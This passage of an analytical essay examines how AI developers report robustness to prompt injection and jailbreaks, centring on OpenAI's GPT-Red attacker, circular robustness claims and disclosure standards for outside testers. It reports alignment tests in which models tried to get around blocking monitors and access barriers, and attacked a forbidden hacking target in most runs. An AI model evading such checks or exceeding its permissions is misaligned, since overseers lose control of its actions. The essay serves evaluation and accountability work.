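The two columns use different units, so only the order of the models can be compared between them. Luna looks slightly safer than Sol against GPT-Red, but it fails more than twice as often on the outside benchmark. Chance might explain the small differences in the GPT-Red column, but in that case the test did not detect a large difference in vulnerability to other attacks. A developer who used the GPT-Red test to choose the safest of the three models for an agent would have had no warning of Luna's vulnerability to those attacks.

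We would expect this pattern if part of GPT-5.6's resistance were specific to GPT-Red. All the models in the family might have learned to handle GPT-Red's methods about equally well but still differ in how they handle other attacks. GPT-Red also started out as GPT-5.5, so it may overlook some of the same things as OpenAI's other models.

Other explanations are possible. GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, so the comparison with GPT-5.6 shows only what the last round of training added. The outside tests may have used different reasoning settings. The benchmark may also concentrate on kinds of attack for which GPT-Red had little training. In that case the training method would not be at fault, but the 0.05% figure would still be a poor guide to how GPT-5.6 handles those attacks.

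Sol is much more vulnerable on some benchmark cases than on others. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every case were equally vulnerable, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 38% of the time, but the measured rate was 20.0%.

Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded far less often, at a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts, which is lower than the rate for a single attempt against Sol. Much lower rates were therefore achievable in July 2026. The result does not show that Opus 5 is ten times as robust against every attacker, because Anthropic also trains its models against attacks, and some of those may resemble the benchmark's.

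### GPT-6

OpenAI continued the approach with its next generation, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), Astra resists 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate on indirect injections therefore fell eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra resists 99.99% of direct injections.

This time, an outside test also showed a clear improvement. Gray Swan tested Sol and Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from its public arenas in early 2026, covering coding, computer use and tool use. The estimated chance of an attack succeeding within 15 attempts was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. Schneier on Security quotes 20.0% for Sol, so the two tests probably used different attacks or settings, and only comparisons within each test are reliable.

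Astra's improvement on Gray Swan's attacks is about threefold, compared with eighteenfold against GPT-Red in internal tests. Part of the difference arises because Gray Swan's figures measure success within 15 attempts, which falls more slowly than success per attempt. If all cases were equally vulnerable, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, a reduction by a factor of about 3.5. Even on that assumption, the gain against GPT-Red is about five times as large.

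The smaller figure better indicates how far Astra's robustness extends, and it is still a substantial gain. Some of that gain may come from safeguards rather than from training the model, because Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. OpenAI says that it also used new robustness training techniques. The test again used stored attacks, collected before Astra's release, so people who could probe Astra might succeed more often.

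A fixed set of attacks can quickly stop being a useful test of robustness. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks from the 2025 contest, but attacks from early 2026 gave an attacker a 27% chance of success within 15 attempts. A developer who tested only against the 2025 attacks would have reported complete robustness.

For jailbreaks, OpenAI has started using attackers that had no part in the training. It built a fixed set of attacks that were likely to succeed against earlier GPT models, and took half of them from a held-out attacker. The table gives the share of attacks that each model refused. The last column gives the highest success rate the held-out attacker could have had against Astra, assuming all of Astra's failures came from that attacker's half.

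| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Held-out attacker's maximum success against Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 5.4% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 3.6% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 10.6% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 3.4% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | 17.0% |

Sol's scores are low partly because OpenAI aimed the chosen attacks at earlier models, so the table exaggerates how much better Astra is in general. The last column doesn't depend on that comparison. Even under the least favourable assumption, the held-out attacker's stored attacks usually failed, which is better evidence of general robustness than another low rate against GPT-Red would be. OpenAI could strengthen this evidence by reporting the two halves separately.

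Astra also improved against attackers that adapt over several turns. OpenAI says these attackers were held out and are quite different from those used in training. OpenAI's internal prompt-injection results for Astra still rely on GPT-Red.

The smaller GPT-6 models seem to have gained less. OpenAI published an update on two of them, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on 7 October. In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones, and that GPT-6 Luna resisted 95.80% of indirect ones. Cross took the indirect figures from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's report, so they are less certain than those for Astra.

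If the test was the same as in August, GPT-6 Sol's failure rate on indirect injections was 2.87%, modestly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77%, while GPT-6 Luna's was 4.20%, worse than GPT-5.6 Luna's 2.94%. OpenAI said in September that both GPT-6 models were substantially more robust than their predecessors. A change of version, settings or test may explain the discrepancy. Either way, a score of 99.99% on direct injections is weak evidence of how a model handles indirect ones.

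OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers new versions of Astra and Sol, and the results above may not apply to them.

### An agent that GPT-Red could not break

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a product. *Dots* are always-on agents, powered by GPT-6 Astra, that read email and handle recurring work with little supervision. In one test, OpenAI sent each of 100 dots 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks written by an internal version of GPT-Red. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. Reading dozens of suspicious emails may make a dot unusually cautious, so in a second test GPT-Red refined a single email over many attempts, each against a dot that had seen none of the earlier ones. All 2,638 valid attempts failed.

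If the attempts are independent, the second result implies a success rate below about 0.11% for such attempts, by the rule of three. But they came from only 100 chains, so they are somewhat weaker evidence than the same number of independent attempts would be. Both tests also used an attacker related to the one that had shaped the model's training.

Human testers, who impersonated colleagues, marketplaces and other agents, had more success than GPT-Red. Dots generally refused to send data to outside addresses, but the testers found problems with how the agents disclosed sensitive information and asked users for confirmation. OpenAI changed the agents' instructions, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It released dots while still working on known vulnerabilities, reasoning that exploiting them usually took a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive user instructions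 or advanced techniques spanning several services. The human testers could combine several services in one attack, while GPT-Red's tests were confined to email, so GPT-Red's lack of successes is compatible with the weaknesses the human testers found.

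## What should a robustness report disclose?

A robustness report should let readers tell whether the attackers, data or judges in the test also shaped the defender's training. If they did, a claim of general robustness based on the test is a *circular robustness claim*. Developers already have most of this information, since they know which attackers wrote their training data and which judge scored it. OpenAI discloses more of it for GPT-6 Astra than it did for GPT-5.6, but still leaves gaps around the GPT-Red tests, which produce its lowest failure rates.

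### What the 2019 checklist covers

Carlini and colleagues wrote their checklist when most research on robustness concerned image classifiers. They ask researchers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, to describe every attack with its settings, and to plot the success rate against the size of the permitted change. Researchers should also report accuracy without an attack and, if the defence can reject inputs, how rejecting more of them affects that accuracy. They should release their code and the exact model they tested, because otherwise outsiders have to rebuild the defence before they can attack it. The team that re-examined nine image defences in 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

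These items cover what an attack does but not where it came from. This omission matters little for image classifiers, because the usual attacks are public formulas. Anyone who reads that a developer trained and tested with PGD can see the overlap. GPT-Red is a private model with private forerunners, so readers can't tell from its name whether it or a forerunner wrote some of the training data. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing only with the training attack, but readers can apply that warning only if the developer identifies the attackers used in training and in testing.

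The checklist has no item for the judge either, since test images come with correct labels. It also doesn't cover who ran the test. That omission matters less when anyone can download the model and repeat the test, which is rarely possible with a commercial model.

### Eight items to report

The list below keeps the parts of the 2019 checklist that still apply and adds what a trained attacker makes necessary.

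| Item | What the developer should report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | What the attacker may know, change and spend, what counts as success, and which safeguards were on | A result for one kind of attacker may not hold for another |
| Origin of each test attacker | Its base model and earlier versions, and whether any of them supplied training data | The defender may have learned that attacker's habits |
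| Level of hold-out | Which of the strings, goals, tasks, attack families and attackers were new | "Held-out" can refer to any of these |
| Judge | Its error rates on this defender, and whether it also scored or selected training data | The defender may have learned to exploit its mistakes |
| Budget curve | Success rates at several numbers of attempts, with the number of tests | One attempt says little about a persistent attacker |
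| Fresh or adaptive attack | The best result, the computation spent, and how the same attacker did against a comparable model | Older attackers may miss the remaining weaknesses |
| Needless refusals | Harmless requests refused and ordinary tasks completed, at the same settings | A model can resist attacks by refusing everything |
| Tester | Who ran the test, with what access, who paid, and who could change the report | The tester may have lacked the means or the freedom to find failures |

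The item on origin has to include earlier versions of the attacker. Otherwise a developer could train a model on one attacker's output, build a slightly different attacker from the same starting point, and truthfully report that the new one supplied no training data.

An average success rate can also hide large differences between types of attack. Cisco, which sells security products, recommends in *Proprietary Problems* that reports break down success rates by attack strategy and separate single messages from longer conversations. In Cisco's tests, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time with a single message and 24.68% over several turns.

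Showing how attack success rises with the number of attempts can be just as revealing. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Gray Swan found that strong prompt injections succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Reporting only the single-attempt rate would have been accurate but badly misleading.

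### What OpenAI's system cards disclose

The table summarises what OpenAI reported about jailbreaks and prompt injection in its July card for GPT-5.6 and its September card for GPT-6 Astra.

| Item | GPT-5.6, July | GPT-6 Astra, September |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Location of injected text; jailbreak tests without the full safeguards | The same for jailbreaks, plus a distinction between direct and indirect injections |
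| Origin of attackers | Known injections and internal jailbreak strategies, with no word on their use in training | GPT-Red, identified as part of the training method, and held-out jailbreak attackers |
| Level of hold-out | Not stated | Stated for jailbreaks but not for GPT-Red's injections |
| Judge | A warning that it must be reliable at high budgets, but no error rates | No error rates |
| Budget curve | Jailbreaks | Jailbreaks and Gray Swan's injections, but only an average for GPT-Red |
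| Fresh or adaptive attack | A large automated search for jailbreaks, and outside testers | Adaptive jailbreak attackers kept out of training |
| Needless refusals | Harmless biology requests | A chart of helpfulness against safety |
| Tester | Four unnamed private organisations and the UK AI Security Institute, with details of their access | Gray Swan, for one injection test |

OpenAI added GPT-Red's results to the GPT-5.6 card in August, and its technical paper on GPT-Red supplies some of the missing details. Neither card's robustness section states whether the judge also took part in training or who paid for the outside tests.

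Developers should report refusals of harmless requests alongside safety so that readers can judge whether a gain in one justifies a loss in the other. In the biology results for GPT-5.6, Sol avoided refusing 98.9% of harmless requests, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5, but its rate of safe answers to the most severe requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%.

A test can also lose its value between one card and the next. OpenAI used only known connector attacks to test the August versions of GPT-5.6 for prompt injection. Less than a month later, it retired that test in the Astra card because recent models had saturated it.

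OpenAI's most useful statement about training concerns *alignment*, which here means whether the model respects restrictions when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September and revised it on 9 September to clarify which alignment tests it had built after Astra's training was complete. One of these tests checks whether the model tries to get around a second model that has just blocked its action. Another checks how it reacts to barriers such as denied access. In the barrier test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barriers in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%.

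The note on another test is more detailed. OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. It designed the test after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which similar exercises played a central part. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to match this test but did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. It adds that a rate of zero on this test doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

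This tells readers in two or three sentences what was and wasn't new. A similar disclosure about GPT-Red's tests would answer most of the questions that Astra's 99.99% score on direct injections leaves open.

Anthropic recently reported attack budgets more clearly than OpenAI did in its averages for GPT-Red. In the comparison quoted by Schneier on Security, attack success rates were 0.2% in one attempt and 2.0% within 15 for Claude Opus 5, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. To judge how well that improvement generalizes, readers would also need to know whether Anthropic trained Opus 5 on attacks from the same source. Google DeepMind has stated that it uses the results of its adaptive attacks to harden later Gemini models, so readers know to treat those attacks as part of those models' training.

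### Gray Swan's methods and commercial ties

Gray Swan supplies much of the outside evidence on prompt injection. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, it writes its own benchmarks, runs new models on them and publishes every result. It keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data. The attacks come from its public competitions, which hide the models' identities. It also publishes a change log and an independence policy, and provides a way to report errors.

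A shared test like this allows comparisons that developers' own cards do not. In November 2026, for example, a single jailbreak attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra.

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes the tracker as independent, but Gray Swan also does business with the companies it tests. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers AI developers evaluations to cite in their model cards and a continuous supply of attack findings to inform their safety training. A developer could therefore get both training attacks and a test score from the same firm. Keeping the test items private prevents training on the exact test, but not on other attacks by the same people, collected in the same way.

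This matters for OpenAI's best outside evidence for Astra, which is Gray Swan's test with attacks from early 2026. Participating developers received attacks to train on after the 2025 contest, and OpenAI doesn't state whether it had likewise received the early 2026 attacks or others from the same competitions. The new competitions offer $300,000 in prizes, according to Kahn, so they should produce many more attacks that developers would want to train on.

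Gray Swan's change log for 2 December also lists a result for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which Gray Swan itself apparently protected. If so, Gray Swan is in the same position as OpenAI with GPT-Red, and readers need to know whether Cygnet was trained on attacks from the competitions.

None of this shows that the results are biased. Gray Swan's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, were unflattering to OpenAI. But a report should still state who paid and who received which attacks, because "independent" is too vague to convey either.

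### What outside testers should disclose

Outside testers can state in a few lines what limited their review, what power the developer had over it and how the developer used that power. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, did this at the start of its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that their review was relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but kept their conclusions.

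Questions about conflicts of interest have to be broad enough to catch them. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, asks in its AEF-1 standard whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this question misses people who recently left the company, consulted for it or are discussing a job there. In one assessment of Anthropic, the answer was "No" even though an evaluator was discussing a job with the company. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

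Bak-Coleman also raises concerns about evaluators funded by a developer's rivals. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its outside assessors. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not rule out the arrangement on that basis. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Evaluators who want access to a developer's next model also have a reason to be lenient with the current one, and that pressure is harder to remove through disclosure.

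*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay protects users, but it means the report must give the attack success rate both before and after the fix.

### What official guidance asks for

Official texts cover evaluators' access more directly than the origin of attacks. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy organisation, the Act mentions only access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A draft implementing text specifies access to model weights, hosting infrastructure and the system's internal state, plus whatever access the developer gives its own employees. With employee-level access, an evaluator could presumably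 check which attackers had supplied training data instead of relying on the developer's account.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also expects developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but states this only in broad terms.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The network brings together ten governments and blocs, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, to cooperate on how to measure advanced AI. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects agreement on best practice to make evaluations easier to compare. The American member institute, CAISI, is part of the standards agency NIST, so the guidance is also the nearest thing to a common position between British and American testers. But even when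 two tests follow identical procedures, their results can mean different things if only one of the models has trained against the attacker.

### Rewriting a circular claim

OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours of automated testing on GPT-5.6 and its safeguards to search for *universal jailbreaks*, which work on many forbidden requests without redesign. With the best jailbreak, an attacker could at first complete 10.0% of the cybersecurity tasks in CyberGym. That share fell to 0% after OpenAI improved the safeguards.

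The left column below turns these facts into a circular claim that OpenAI did not make. OpenAI presented the 0% as a result for one attack and also reported the outside testers' successes. *X* and *N* stand for numbers that a full report would supply.

| Circular version | Non-circular version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Our safeguards are robust to universal jailbreaks. | Our safeguards now block one universal jailbreak that used to get past them. | The claim covers only the attack tested |
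| We searched for jailbreaks for over 700,000 GPU-hours. | We searched for over 700,000 GPU-hours and improved the safeguards using what we found. *X* of those hours came after the improvements. | Readers can tell how hard anyone searched for a way past the final version |
| The strongest attack succeeds 0% of the time. | With this attack, a user could complete 10.0% of CyberGym tasks before the improvements and none of *N* tasks afterwards. With blocking off, the figure was 83.0%. | The rate has a unit, a sample size, a starting point and a control |
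| Outside experts tested the system, and we addressed their findings. | UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing, often within hours. We worked to fix those it reported, and it expects further testing to find similar ones. | Readers learn what a new attacker achieved |

The control in the third line is useful because some jailbreaks make a model less capable. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.6% of the tasks without the jailbreak, so this jailbreak barely reduced its capability, and the safeguards caused the fall to 0%.

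The last line changes the conclusion most. The circular version suggests that the system is secure against universal jailbreaks, but UK AISI kept finding new ones. UK AISI had help that real attackers lack, including the exact policy wording, the safety monitor's reasoning and live feedback from the filters. A complete report would disclose that access, since attackers without it would probably need longer.

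### Objections to disclosure

**Disclosure could help attackers.** The eight items don't require a developer to publish a working attack. Reporting little training against image-based injections would still show attackers where to start, but they could find a weak area themselves by trying a few methods. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works. They make an exception for secrets, such as cryptographic keys, that are easy to replace and that an attacker can't extract by querying the system. By that standard, a developer may keep its test attacks secret, but it shouldn't rely on hiding the fact that GPT-Red wrote training data.

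Some details deserve protection. OpenAI withholds parts of its biological threat models because they could help someone cause harm, but has shared them with selected outside parties. A public report can disclose that a restricted section exists and name who has checked it.

**Disclosure could leak held-out tests.** To limit leaks, SecureBio, which evaluates models for biological risks, adds marker strings to its tests so that copies are easier to trace, and looks for tasks that have become public. It forbids developers to train on the tests, withholds the solutions to private ones, and gives developers only overall scores so that they can't optimise for particular tasks. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that developers give their private tests to outside organisations, which could run them on many companies' models without publishing the tests.

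Cisco advises reporting each attack strategy separately, which conflicts with publishing only overall scores. But more detailed results also help the developer learn what to train against. As a compromise, testers can publish results by broad category while a test is in use and release full details after they retire it. They can disclose the origin of the attacker and judge from the start, because doing so doesn't reveal any test items.

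**Outside testing takes time.** The four private organisations tested GPT-5.6 for over a month, and the latest arrangements are longer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations would assess its models and safeguards from within the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Few developers would delay every release that long, but most of the eight items need no outside tester. A short test can also be worth running, since UK AISI succeeded within hours.

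Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that leading developers pay for evaluations through a common fund, so that evaluators depend less on the company they are testing. The money would still come from the industry, so evaluators should disclose it, but they need not reject it.

**Outside testers may not get enough access.** OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive and that many safety researchers think it falls far short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the organisation's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement. That right stops a developer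 from presenting a restricted test as thorough, though it doesn't give the tester more access.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra is concerned about the risk of losing control of AI, where it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the benchmarks. Published evidence lets other scientists reach their own conclusions and see which evaluators do careful work. Cotra concedes that readers will never see everything. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, for example, it published its methods but not its prompts or code.

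Developers can also treat a list of items as a box-ticking exercise. Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist blindly, and point out that some of the strongest defences don't satisfy every item. A developer could also fill in all eight items here for a model that is easy to break, but the report would at least contain what a critic needs to design a better test.
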